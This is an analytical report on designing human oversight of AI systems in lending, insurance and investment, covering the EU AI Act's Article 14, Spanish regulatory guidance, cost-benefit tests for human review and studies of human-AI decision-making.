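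Article 14 of the Act sets out what human oversight of a high-risk system involves. Providers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". As appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect when it behaves unexpectedly
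- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely, with a "stop" button or something similar.

Article 14 doesn't prescribe any of the three forms of oversight. An officer can override a loan decision before it takes effect, a monitor can press the stop button, and someone in command can decide not to use the model. For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, the Act usually requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. It has no similar requirement for loans, so a lender can choose its own arrangement as long as the oversight is effective.

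Spain's AI supervision agency gives more definite advice in its non-binding guide to Article 14 (AESIA, 2025). It recommends that human-in-command should always apply, because a person is ultimately responsible for the system. It usually recommends human-in-the-loop for high-risk uses, even at high volumes. It doesn't particularly recommend human-on-the-loop, because the effects on people's rights may be hard to reverse.

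AESIA defines human-on-the-loop more narrowly than monitoring with the power to intervene. Under its definition, the system acts and a person can reverse the action afterwards. The objection is therefore stronger here than against a monitor who can stop a fault within minutes. It is reasonable for large loans, because a family that misses out on a house after a wrongful refusal gets little from a reversal two months later.

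One of AESIA's examples is a system that proposes how much public aid a family should get. An official must validate each amount, partly because the decision affects people's lives and partly because it isn't urgent. Consumer loan decisions are similar in both respects. AESIA leaves the final choice of oversight to the organisation using the system, which must document that choice. For every form of oversight, AESIA advises having a way to switch the system off immediately, a plan for carrying on without it, and a record of both the system's proposal and the person's final action.

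AESIA also suggests a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs to test whether reviewers notice. It would limit this mode to test environments, since a deliberate error in a live system could lead to an actual wrong decision. A lender that mixes fake applications with real ones should therefore make sure that the fake ones cannot trigger a payment.

The Act originally set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments made in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including credit scoring and insurance pricing. Meanwhile, lenders in the EU must still follow Article 22 of the GDPR.

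### Re-rating as the record grows

A risk rating made before launch relies largely on guesses. Kandikatla and Radeljić recommend "dynamic oversight", in which the firm keeps watching the system's performance and adjusts the oversight as the system or its risks change. They don't specify how much evidence should justify a change. A lender that wants to move small loans from human approval to monitoring can use simple statistics to estimate roughly how much it needs.

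Suppose the lender is worried about serious mistakes, such as scoring an application with someone else's income. If a share *q* of decisions contain such a mistake, the chance of finding none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*q*. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%, the lender needs about 300 careful reviews that find no serious mistakes. For 0.1%, it needs about 3,000.

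A low override rate is evidence of a good model only if the reviewers can find its mistakes. Suppose officers override 1% of the model's decisions because of errors, but catch only ten of 40 errors planted to test them. If they catch real errors at the same rate, the model's true error rate is about 4%, not 1%. It could be higher, because real errors are often less obvious than planted ones. A lender that takes the low override rate as proof of a good model could remove the reviewers when the rate was low only because they were too rushed to find the errors.

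Some mistakes don't show up in a review. The lender approves 3,000 loans in two and a half days, but may need about six months to learn whether the model underestimated the risk of default. The loans also aren't fully independent. If interest rates rise, many borrowers may struggle to repay at the same time, so thousands of loans from a good year are weak evidence of how the model will perform in a bad one.

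Moving in stages makes sense. The lender could begin with officers approving every loan, then let the model decide loans of up to £1,000, and raise the limit to £10,000 once the first borrowers have had time to default. At each stage, officers keep reviewing a random sample of loans, which provides evidence and keeps them in practice.

Not every system should move up through these stages. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields including banking, payments and insurance. Two of the four researchers had previously published a five-level scale of increasing autonomy in software engineering, but the team concluded from the interviews that higher levels "are not inherently better". In their view, the authority an organisation gives to AI should match its ability to test, contain and oversee the AI, because too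 much authority creates risk and too little creates needless friction. This is still a hypothesis, and it concerns the use of AI to build software, but it suggests that a bank with a good model and weak monitoring should improve its monitoring before it lets the model decide more loans.

### When to move back

The lender should decide in advance what would bring back human approval. Four kinds of change are good reasons:

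- Officers find more mistakes in the random sample than the lender's limit allows.
- The supplier changes the model, or the firm gives the system new powers, such as letting an agent that reads invoices pay them too.
- The customers or the economy change so much that past results are a poor guide.
- The people who would take over from the system have left or are out of practice.

Setting the limit on mistakes takes care because small samples vary by chance. Suppose officers check 60 of the model's decisions a day and 1% contain a mistake. They will find two or more mistakes on about one day in eight, even though the model's error rate hasn't changed. A lender that reacted every time would keep switching between forms of oversight.

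Over 20 working days the officers check 1,200 decisions and expect to find 12 mistakes, a rate of 1%. If the monthly limit is 24 mistakes, they would reach it by chance only about once in 700 months at that rate. But if the rate doubles to 2%, they still have only about an even chance of reaching the limit in any given month. The monthly limit therefore suits slow deterioration, and the lender needs an alarm on the approval rate for sudden faults.

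A breach should bring back approval automatically, because otherwise the head of lending could argue that each bad month was an exception. Loosening the oversight again should need a decision by the credit committee. The lender might also set a lower limit for loosening than for tightening, so that a model has to do clearly better before oversight is loosened.

To move back to human-in-the-loop, the lender needs 32 more officers. It can't hire and train them immediately, so it may have to take fewer applications until they are ready. If it keeps the same volume and rushes the reviews, officers will still review each application but won't have enough time to check it properly.

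A firm may need different forms of oversight for different actions by the same AI agent. Singapore's Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, a framework for controlling agents while they work, covers how firms authorise actions, when human oversight starts and what firms record about consequential decisions, according to Fintech News Singapore. An insurer might only monitor an agent while it reads invoices, but require approval before it pays a supplier whose bank details have just changed. The insurer can then loosen or tighten the rule for payments without re-rating the agent's other actions.

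## Does greater risk justify more human control?

Risk matrices and laws such as the EU's AI Act share the idea that people should have more control over riskier decisions. That idea depends on an argument with five premises:

1. Errors cost more in high-risk decisions.
2. People catch some of the system's errors.
3. They add few errors of their own.
4. The losses they prevent exceed the cost of the review.
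5. Someone must be answerable for grave decisions.

Errors in high-risk decisions do more harm, almost by definition. A firm can measure how many errors its reviewers catch, how many they introduce and what their time costs. There is also a moral and legal argument that someone should be answerable for these decisions, which could justify human control even if review made them less accurate.

### When review pays

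To test the argument, a firm can compare what a reviewer saves with what the review costs. It needs six quantities:

- *p* is the share of the system's outputs that are wrong.
- *c* is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches.
- *L* is the loss from an error that nobody catches.
- *f* is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides.
- *M* is the loss from a wrongful override.
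- *k* is the cost of reviewing one case.

Review pays when

*p* · *c* · *L* > (1 − *p*) · *f* · *M* + *k*

The left side is the average loss the reviewer prevents per case. The right side is the average loss the reviewer causes per case, plus the cost of the reviewer's time. An error here means a decision that accurate information would have reversed. If a sound borrower loses their job a year later and defaults, the approval wasn't an error in this sense, and no reviewer could have foreseen the default.

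Suppose the lender's model gets 5% of its 2,000 daily applications wrong and the officers catch 60% of these errors. Suppose also that a wrongful override costs as much as a missed error, so *L* = *M*. If the officers wrongly override 5% of the model's correct decisions, they fix 60 errors a day and add 95. The lender then makes 135 wrong decisions a day instead of 100. If they wrongly override only 2%, they add 38 errors, and the total falls to 78.

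The officer saves an average of 0.030*L* per decision by correcting errors. If the officer wrongly overrides 5% of correct decisions, those overrides lose 0.0475*L*, so review does more harm than good however large *L* is. At a 2% rate, the loss falls to 0.019*L*, leaving a gain of 0.011*L* before the cost of the officer's time. If each review takes ten minutes and that time costs £5, review is worth its cost only when an error costs more than about £455.

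Raising the cost of an error increases the savings from good review and the losses from bad review in the same proportion. At the 5% rate, review costs the lender an average of £17.50 per decision when an error costs £1,000, and £17,500 when an error costs £1 million, excluding the officer's pay. Higher stakes alone therefore don't settle whether a person should review a decision.

The lender can estimate which kind it has by checking a sample of overrides. Leaving aside the cost of time, when *L* = *M*, review pays only if more than half of the overrides are right. In the example, 60 of 155 overrides (39%) are right at the 5% rate, and 60 of 98 (61%) at the 2% rate.

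Officers can't adjust *c* and *f* separately, because an officer who overrides at the slightest doubt catches more errors but also spoils more good decisions. When a lot is at stake, officers may read files more carefully, which helps, but they may also just refuse more people, which could easily make things worse.

Improving the model also makes review harder to justify, and review that used to help can become harmful even if the officers perform as well as before. If the model's error rate falls to 1%, the officers have only 20 errors a day to find, and they catch 12. They do more harm than good if they wrongly override more than about 0.6% of correct decisions.

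### When a missed error costs much more than an override

The result changes when *L* is much larger than *M*. The insurer that pays £48,000 to a forger may lose all of it, but holding a genuine payment for a day might cost £50. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and a clerk catches 60% of the frauds, review prevents an average loss of £28.80 per payment. Wrongly holding 5% of the genuine payments costs an average of £2.50 per payment, and the clerk's time costs £5. Review therefore saves a net £21.30 per payment, even though only about one in 84 of the payments the clerk holds is fraudulent.

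With the lender's figures and a 5% rate of wrongful overrides, a missed error needs to cost only about 1.6 times as much as a wrongful override for review to break even, before counting the cost of time.

For loans, the balance depends on whether the model proposes approval or refusal. Suppose a typical wrong approval goes to someone whose true risk of default is 40% and costs the lender an expected £900. A typical wrong refusal turns away someone whose true risk is 8% and loses the lender an expected profit of £220. Assume in both cases that officers catch 60% of errors and wrongly override 2% of correct decisions.

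| Model's proposal | Average saving from review | Average loss from wrongful overrides | Cost of time | Result for the lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | £27.00 | £4.18 | £5 | Gains £17.82 |
| Refuse | £6.60 | £17.10 | £5 | Loses £15.50 |

In this example, which decisions the lender should review depends on whose losses it counts, and the term "high risk" does not specify that. A lender that considers only its own profit would review approvals and leave refusals to the model, which is the opposite of what refused applicants need. If it also counts £1,000 in extra interest that a wrongly refused applicant pays elsewhere, the saving from reviewing refusals rises to £36.60, which is more than the review costs. A full account would also include the harm that an unaffordable loan does to the borrower.

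### What happens when people and AI decide together

The evidence gives little reason to assume that adding a person improves a good system. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the two together did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

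The losses came mainly from decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, as a credit officer does. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by an average of 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by an average of 0.54 standard deviations.

One set of experiments shows the difference using the same interface, similar participants and an AI that was 73% accurate in both tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant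 difference on average.

These experiments are now old and used much weaker AI than today's. Their results also varied greatly, and most came from researchers' own set-ups rather than working firms. But as AI improves, the unfavourable case, in which the machine outperforms the human, becomes more common.

A reviewer can still help a stronger system if the two make different errors. Suppose an officer and a model each misjudge 10% of files, independently. They disagree on 18% of files and are both wrong on only 1%, so carefully rechecking the disagreements could remove most of the errors. If they always misjudge the same files, they never disagree and the officer adds nothing. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which groups of doctors and AI models were more accurate than either alone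 because their errors differed and cancelled out. But those groups pooled several opinions, which is different from having one officer approve a model's proposal.

Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a person and a model will work well together. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) cites theorems showing that a combination generally can't beat both its members if the rule for combining them uses only their overall accuracy. The lender has to know which kinds of case the person and the model each get right.

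People also tend to double-count evidence that they share with the model. Suppose an applicant's risk of default is 5% before considering two missed payments, which double the odds and raise the risk to 9.5%. The model's warning already reflects those missed payments. An officer who treats the warning as fresh evidence doubles the odds again, reaches 17%, and refuses a loan that the lender should make. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses this kind of double-counting mathematically. Seeing the AI's answer always helps when the person and the AI have little evidence in common. When they share a moderate amount, a sufficiently capable AI still helps, but a weak one makes the person's decisions worse, so it is better to withhold its answer.

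### Sending people only the uncertain cases

If people improve decisions in some cases and worsen them in others, a firm can send them only the cases where they help. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this on fact-checking. Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, and earned more for accurate answers. They could search the web, which the AI, GPT-4o, could not do. GPT-4o gave a probability that each statement was true, which the researchers had adjusted to match how often such statements were true.

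In the first stage, 1,501 people saw the AI's probability for every statement. When that probability was near 0% or 100%, they did worse than if they had followed it. When it was 50%, which is no better than a guess, they were right 62% of the time. The researchers calculated that the AI should decide alone when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and that people should decide the rest. They then tested this and other arrangements on 2,000 new participants.

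| Who decides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People decide everything, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| The AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| The AI decides clear cases; people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% |
| The AI decides clear cases; people decide the rest with its probability | 74.9% |

Dividing the cases between people and the AI worked better than giving them all to either. Showing people the AI's probability in the uncertain cases made no significant difference, so a lender might let its officers judge referred files without seeing it, to avoid anchoring their judgment. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) likewise found in an earlier radiology study, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, that the best design usually gives a case to a person or to the AI, and rarely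 to a person assisted by the AI.

The participants made mistakes mainly because they were overconfident. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. They also made less effort when the AI's rating was more certain, spending about 40% less time on a statement rated 100% likely to be true than on one rated 50%. Credit officers may make different mistakes, since the radiologists weren't overconfident about their own predictions but gave the AI's too little weight.

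Selective referral can make the lender's weaker officers useful. Suppose 80 of its 100 daily errors are among the 400 least certain applications and 20 are among the other 1,600. Officers who catch 60% of errors and wrongly override 5% of correct decisions would raise the daily total from 100 errors to 135 if they reviewed every application. If they reviewed only the 400 least certain, they would fix 48 errors and add 16, reducing the total to 68. At ten minutes per application, this would take about 67 hours a day, which ten officers could manage.

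A loan decision is uncertain when the applicant's chance of default is close to the lender's cut-off. If the cut-off is 14%, an applicant with a 50% chance of default is a clear refusal, even though nobody knows whether that applicant would repay. This is why, in the earlier example, applicants with a chance of default between 10% and 18% go to officers.

The stakes affect how likely an error must be to justify a review. Suppose officers catch 60% of errors and wrongly override 2% of correct decisions, with *L* = *M* and a review cost of £5. If an error costs £100, review pays when the chance of an error is above about 11%. If an error costs £1,000, the threshold falls to 4%. It never falls below 3.2%, however much an error costs, because below that point the officers add more errors than they fix. Greater risk therefore justifies more review up to a limit, and the firm can lower that limit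 only by having better reviewers or by reviewing cases where a missed error costs more than a wrong override.

The method fails when a model makes an error with high confidence. If a false income figure produces a risk estimate of 3%, no officer will see the file, so the lender still needs random checks and review triggers that the model can't influence.

Better AI also shrinks the share of cases worth referring to people. In an August 2026 revision of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, and giving it web access. Sol alone classified 86.4% of the statements correctly. If people made every decision with its help, accuracy would fall to a predicted 83.0%. The best arrangement would send people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would beat Sol alone by only 0.4 percentage points. These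 predictions are based on how people behaved in 2024. The figures also understate Sol's accuracy, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors that the researchers examined were faults or ambiguities in the answer key.

The participants were members of the public checking facts, whereas an officer who can phone an applicant may know things no model does. So the lender has to find out whether its officers do better than its model on the files it refers to them.

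### The savings-bank experiment

A human adviser can also affect what customers do with advice, whether or not the adviser improves it. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, studied this with a large German savings bank that was considering letting customers invest in personal loans to other people. The experiment, run in 2021, used a neural network that predicted loan defaults, not a language model.

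The researchers trained the network on more than a million past loans from a lending platform, using seven facts about each, such as its size, its interest rate and the borrower's income. It predicted defaults with 73% accuracy. Then 27 experienced bankers each assessed ten loans, first alone and then again after seeing the network's risk rating. The bankers had the final say and earned €10 for each correct recommendation in two randomly chosen assessments.

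The bankers moved towards the AI's view, and their final recommendations matched the AI's 70% of the time. These recommendations were about 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In terms of the inequality, the errors the bankers fixed and the errors they added roughly cancelled out.

In the second stage, researchers recruited 137 customers at two branches and analysed the answers of 130. Each customer decided whether to invest €100 in each of ten loans, received advice, and decided again. At least one participant in ten would receive the actual result of one of their decisions. The customers fell at random into three groups:

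- 45 received the AI's advice and knew that it came from an AI.
- 42 received the bankers' final advice and knew that a banker had worked with an AI.
- 43 received the same advice as the second group, but believed that it came from a banker alone.

The AI and the bankers were each right about seven of the ten loans. Even so, customers were 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow advice from a banker working with AI than advice from AI alone, after the researchers adjusted for differences in the advice and the customers. For the four loans where the two sources gave the same advice, customers followed it 79% of the time when they knew a banker was involved and 68% of the time when they didn't. Hiding the AI's part made no significant difference, so customers were probably responding to the banker rather than to the idea of two advisers checking each other.

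The estimated effect was larger for riskier investments. For loans that the adviser rated above moderate risk, the banker's involvement increased how often customers followed the advice by 21.3 percentage points. For the other loans, the estimate was 9.4 points, which could be due to chance. Yang and colleagues call this split "not conclusive by any means", and the gap between the two estimates is small relative to their margins of error.

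Customers' payoffs after advice were also about 45% higher with a banker and AI than with AI alone. The gain came from the riskier loans, with no difference for the safer ones. Because everyone chose among the same ten loans, these figures depend heavily on how a few of them turned out.

In 2024, the researchers ran an online version with 87 usable participants to find out why people followed the banker more. This time everyone saw the same advice and learned that it was right about 70% of the time. Participants were still 7 percentage points more likely to follow it if a banker had been involved. They didn't think bankers were especially accurate. Their answers pointed to emotional trust, meaning they felt more comfortable relying on a person, particularly when unsure of their own decisions.

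The experiment therefore supports human involvement in risky investments for a reason the five premises leave out. The bankers made customers more willing to use the advice without making it more accurate, and the advice was good enough that customers benefited from using it. The same reassurance would also lead customers to follow bad advice, and they might follow it most readily when the investment was risky. A bank that puts an adviser's name on an AI's recommendations thus has a stronger duty to check them. The experiment can't show whether customers would have done better still with a banker who used no AI, because no group was advised that way.

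### Oversight as an excuse for a bad system

One weakness of the inequality as a guide to policy is that review looks most worthwhile when the system is at its worst. Suppose a lender buys a model that gets 20% of its decisions wrong. Officers who catch 60% of errors and wrongly override 2% of correct decisions easily satisfy the inequality, because they fix 12 errors in every 100 decisions and add fewer than two. But customers still get almost ten wrong decisions in every 100, nearly twice as many as they would from the 5% model with no review. Satisfying the inequality therefore shows that review improves the system, but not that the lender should be using it.

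Green (2021) makes a related objection to the rules themselves. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* surveys 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and finds two flaws. First, people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them. Second, because the policies assume that they can, requiring oversight makes it acceptable to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing what is wrong with them. Agencies and suppliers gain a false sense of security and can shift the blame to the system's operators.

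Time pressure is part of the problem. Green told the *Financial Times* that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, as Hindi (2025) reports in *Green*. A lender whose officers have 2.4 minutes per file could still cite their reviews when a regulator asks how it protects applicants.

Green would replace this reliance on individual reviewers with institutional oversight in two stages. First, an agency must justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. Second, the public must be able to review this justification, and the agency can adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

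A private lender could run its own version of the first stage. Before launch, it would compare the model with the existing process and with simpler alternatives, then plant errors and measure *c* and *f* with real officers working at normal speed. If the officers failed the test, the lender would have to improve the review, narrow the model's use or drop it. The lender would then have to prove that the review works, whereas under a rule that merely requires a reviewer, applicants are left to discover that it doesn't.

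The second stage is harder to apply to finance. A bank's customers don't vote on its credit model, and publishing every detail could help fraudsters. A financial supervisor could approve the riskiest uses on the public's behalf, but approval takes time, and an overworked supervisor could accept a weak justification without proper scrutiny, just as an overworked officer does with a file. Delay also does harm if existing human decisions are worse than the model's.

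Green's pessimism about reviewers now looks too general, since the fact-checkers improved on GPT-4o when given only the uncertain cases. That result depended on measuring what people could add before giving them the job, as Green wants agencies to do.

### Reasons that don't depend on accuracy

People may want human control over serious decisions even if that control prevents no errors. There are three common reasons for this, and each calls for a different oversight arrangement.

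**Accountability** means that someone has to explain a decision, put right any harm it caused and face consequences if they acted badly. For a lending system, that person should be the executive who authorised it and can change or stop it, not the loan officer, who controls only individual files. Requiring an officer to approve high-risk loans therefore adds little accountability unless the officer has real discretion.

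**Contestability** means that a person affected by a decision can challenge it and have it changed. This requires notice of the decision, reasons specific enough to dispute, and a reviewer who can consider new evidence and reverse the result. It doesn't require anyone to approve each decision beforehand. Suppose the model refuses 800 applicants a day, 40 of them wrongly, and 80 applicants appeal, including 20 of those wrongly refused. One appeal in four then involves an error, compared with one in 20 of all refusals, so officers who review only appeals see five times as many errors per case. At 30 minutes each, the appeals take 40 hours, half the time ten officers work in a day.

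But the other 20 wrongly refused applicants never appeal, and some successful appeals come too late to help. Where harm is quick and hard to reverse, the applicant needs a chance to respond before the decision takes effect.

**Dignity** is the hardest of the three to define. The concern is that a serious decision about someone's life shouldn't treat them only as a set of data points, even if the decision is accurate. Respecting dignity requires a person who listens to the applicant, considers their particular situation and can change the outcome as a result. An officer who refuses an application without reading the file doesn't meet this requirement.

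A decision can affect someone's dignity even when the financial risk is small. Closing a pensioner's only account may be humiliating even though it involves very little money, while a bank can lose £50 million on an automated bond trade without treating anyone disrespectfully. So if the reason for human control is dignity, the firm should select cases for it by their effect on the person rather than the size of the loss. It should probably also let customers choose between a person and a machine, because some would rather have a quick automated answer than explain a divorce or an illness to a stranger.

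Defending human control on these grounds doesn't prevent the errors it causes. If the officers who wrongly override 5% of correct decisions had to review every application, 35 more decisions a day would be wrong. Some of those errors would deny loans to people who should have had them, even if an officer discussed the decision with them respectfully.

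## Does a longer investment horizon justify more human control?

A lender makes thousands of decisions a day, so it can count how many of its model's errors its loan officers catch. A pension scheme choosing an infrastructure fund makes only a handful of such decisions in a decade and waits about 15 years for each result. That wait is its investment horizon, the time between committing money and the date by which it wants the result.

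Forecasting over a long horizon is hard for both people and automated systems. Distant outcomes are less predictable, there are fewer past cases to learn from, and feedback comes too late to correct mistakes. People often cite these difficulties as reasons for more human control. They also argue that the economy and the client's needs change along the way, and that some commitments are hard to reverse. These changes and commitments give people something useful to do even if they forecast no better than a machine.

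### Predictability and the cost of an error

In *When to Trust Robots with Decisions, and When Not To* (2016), Vasant Dhar, a New York University professor who founded a hedge fund that trades using machine learning, maps which decisions to automate. The map's two axes are predictability, meaning how much better than chance the best current systems do, and the cost of each error.

Dhar puts a coin toss at the unpredictable end and long-term investing next to it. Short-term trading and then high-frequency trading are more predictable, but only marginally. Card-fraud detection and spam filtering come further along, and driverless cars are near the predictable end. An upward-sloping line, the "automation frontier", separates decisions for machines from decisions for people, so a decision with costlier errors must be more predictable before Dhar would automate it. High-frequency trading is on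 the machines' side because each error costs little compared with the benefits of reliable trading on a large scale. People "don't really stand a chance" there, as Dhar told Lorica (2016), in *Is 2016 the year you let robots manage your money?*

The map doesn't show that long-term investing should be left to people, because it compares machines with chance, not with people. Dhar also writes that people do poorly at long-term investing, "typically no better than random", so giving them the decisions wouldn't typically improve the odds. If nobody can forecast well, an investor should depend less on forecasts, for example by spreading the money widely, keeping fees low and limiting the size of any one commitment. Those are decisions about the mandate, the client's instructions on what a manager may do, and a person can make them without predicting anything.

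Dhar's book *Thinking With Machines* (2025) includes a later version of the map, called the "trust heatmap", with the same two axes. Acronym's *BTS* quotes its reasoning that trusting an algorithm means accepting either that its errors are rare enough or that their consequences are small enough. Positions on both maps can change as technology and regulation change. Dhar has since changed his mind about whether AI can help with long-term investing, but not about whether people should trust it blindly.

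### How long it takes to tell skill from luck

Suppose a strategy beats its benchmark, such as a stock index, by an average of 3 percentage points a year, and this excess typically varies by 6 points from year to year. Dividing the first number by the second gives a ratio *S*, here 0.5. Over *T* years, the expected total excess grows in proportion to *T*, but the part due to luck grows only with √*T*, because good and bad years partly cancel out. Their ratio is *S*√*T*.

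Statisticians usually want this ratio to reach about 2, since luck alone takes it that far from zero only about one time in 20. The number of years needed is therefore

*T* ≈ (2/*S*)²

| Average excess return a year | Yearly variability | *S* | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 6% | 1 | 4 |
| 3% | 6% | 0.5 | 16 |
| 2% | 6% | 0.33 | 36 |
| 2.8% | 11.5% | 0.24 | 68 |

The third row is an example from Advisor.ca, which gives 6% as representative of actively managed US share funds. The fourth is for a strategy of buying cheap shares, from AdvisorAnalyst's *Are Three-Year Track Records Meaningful?*

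These waits are optimistic, because a strategy with exactly that much skill has only about an even chance of reaching a ratio of 2 in the time shown. It needs roughly twice as long for an 80% chance. Picking the best performer from a large group adds another problem, because about one unskilled manager in 40 will reach a ratio of 2 by luck. If a scheme tries 40 worthless models, on average one of them will look good.

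Long-term investors have a further handicap because they make fewer bets. In 1989 the economist Richard Grinold set out what investors call the fundamental law of active management, which *Rethinking The Fundamental Law* (2017) restates:

*S* = skill per bet × √(independent bets a year)

Skill here is the correlation between forecasts and results, so zero is guesswork and one is perfect foresight. A skill of 0.02 is roughly equivalent to calling 51% of coin tosses correctly. An investor with that skill who makes 2,500 independent bets a year has an *S* of 0.02 × 50 = 1 and needs four years to prove it. With 25 bets a year, the same investor has an *S* of 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 and needs 400 years.

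Both investors need the same 10,000 bets, but one makes them more slowly. The number of bets needed is four divided by the square of the skill. Dhar, interviewed by The Motley Fool (2026), illustrated the value of repetition with the tennis player Roger Federer, who won only 54% of points but about 80% of 1,526 matches. By the same formula, it would take about 625 points to show that a player who wins 54% of them is better than even.

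Suppose the pension scheme makes five infrastructure commitments in a decade, and its system has a skill of 0.3, which would be extraordinary. The system would need about 44 commitments, or nearly 90 years, to prove this. The scheme's investment committee would need just as long to prove its own skill. This is a reason to distrust confident claims about either, and it doesn't favour people over machines.

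The bets also have to be independent. If 25 loans go to toll roads that all do worse when fuel prices rise, they are closer to one bet than to 25. Ang, Azimbayev and Kim (2026) raise a similar problem with AI agents in *The Self-Driving Portfolio*. If 21 agents use different methods but share one language model, they may make the same mistakes, and what look like 21 separate opinions would then be a single bet.

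Testing on past markets can give a firm years of evidence about a simple trading rule, but a language model's training data may include what happened next. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. A backtest over such a period partly measures memory, so evidence free of this problem can only build up after the model's training ends.

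### What someone monitoring the results can see

A scheme might drop any strategy that is behind its benchmark after three years. It would then drop about 19% of skilled strategies with an *S* of 0.5 and keep half of the strategies with no skill.

Wang's benchmark shows that one year of returns is too short to detect modest skill. It measured alpha, the part of an agent's return not explained by movements in the market and in types of shares such as growth stocks. With about a year of daily returns, the typical margin of error (one standard error) was 7.2 percentage points a year. With that much uncertainty, it would take about 50 years of returns to distinguish a true alpha of 2 points a year from zero. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, which rules out very large skill but not a modest amount.

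Software that learns from its own results has the same difficulty. In the system that Ang and colleagues describe, one agent compares past forecasts with returns over a rolling three-year window and rewrites the other agents' instructions. Eighteen asset classes over three years give at most 54 yearly results. Even if they were independent, only a skill above about 0.27 could be distinguished from luck, so the agent could easily rewrite instructions that had produced poor forecasts only by chance. Ang and colleagues accept that it will take time to find out whether the agent's changes help.

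Slow feedback may also make the forecasts worse. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) simulated markets in which AI agents bet on future events. When the result was two years away instead of four days, prices were less accurate and trading was thinner, although the agents had the same information. The effect in a real market could be larger or smaller.

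A monitor can still catch data errors, limit breaches and unexpected fees within days. Assumptions take longer to check, but far less time than final returns. If the system assumed that a toll road would carry 40,000 vehicles a day and it carries 30,000, the scheme learns this within months. It may be unable to get its money back, but it can correct the assumption before the next commitment. The scheme therefore needs a written list of the assumptions behind each investment, each with the figure that would show it to be wrong.

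### When the client's needs change

An investment can become unsuitable even if the forecast behind it is sound. Suppose a saver puts £60,000 into shares for a retirement 20 years away, then decides to use the money to buy a house in two years. In 2020 the main US share index lost a third of its value in 23 trading days. A fall like that just before the purchase would leave the saver with £40,000, though it might hardly matter to someone with 20 years to wait.

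Client control over goals is worth having even if the machine is the better forecaster. A saver knows about a plan to buy a house before it appears in any model's data. A system can collect updates on such changes every year and calculate their effects, but only the saver can decide that a house matters more than early retirement. For a pension scheme, the equivalent changes might be an employer in financial trouble or many members wanting to withdraw their money.

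Changes in the economy are a weaker reason for human control. A model built on a decade of low interest rates may fail when rates rise, but so may a manager who has worked only in that decade. People have an advantage only if they notice that the conditions the model relies on no longer hold. They are more likely to notice if someone wrote those conditions down at the start.

### Checking before an irreversible commitment

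Suppose the scheme's system proposes committing £50 million to an infrastructure fund. Its forecast has tolls rising with inflation, but a clause in the documents caps the rises at 2% a year. Other investors know about the cap, so the fund is fairly priced, but it doesn't suit a scheme whose pensions rise with inflation.

If the fund traded on an exchange, the scheme could sell its holding at a cost of perhaps 0.5%, or £250,000. Because the fund is unlisted, the cost might be 20%, or £10 million. Assume that 5% of proposals contain an error like this and that a specialist who charges £50,000 to read the documents would catch 60% of such errors.

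| | Listed fund | Unlisted fund |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of leaving | £250,000 | £10 million |
| Average saving from the check | £7,500 | £300,000 |
| Cost of the check | £50,000 | £50,000 |
| Result | Loses £42,500 | Gains £250,000 |

The specialist is equally skilled in both cases, but the check pays only where leaving is expensive. This applies the earlier test of when review pays, treating the cost of leaving as the loss from a missed error. If the specialist also rejects 2% of sound funds, and each rejection costs the scheme £500,000 in missed returns, the average gain falls by £9,500. The check then breaks even when leaving costs about £2 million, or 4% of the commitment. If keeping the unsuitable fund would do less than £10 million of harm, the scheme would keep it, and the check would save correspondingly less.

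Human review has to happen before the scheme signs the contract. Infrastructure funds often collect investors' money in stages over several years, and an investor that refuses a later payment can face heavy penalties. A trustee who approves each payment may therefore have almost no choice, despite appearing to have a lot of control.

None of this depends directly on the length of the horizon. A young saver may plan to hold an index fund for 40 years but can sell it in a day, while an insurer's payment to a forger takes seconds and may never be recovered. Requiring approval for every investment with a horizon above ten years would waste reviewers' time on index funds, whereas a rule based on the cost of leaving would have them review the infrastructure fund.

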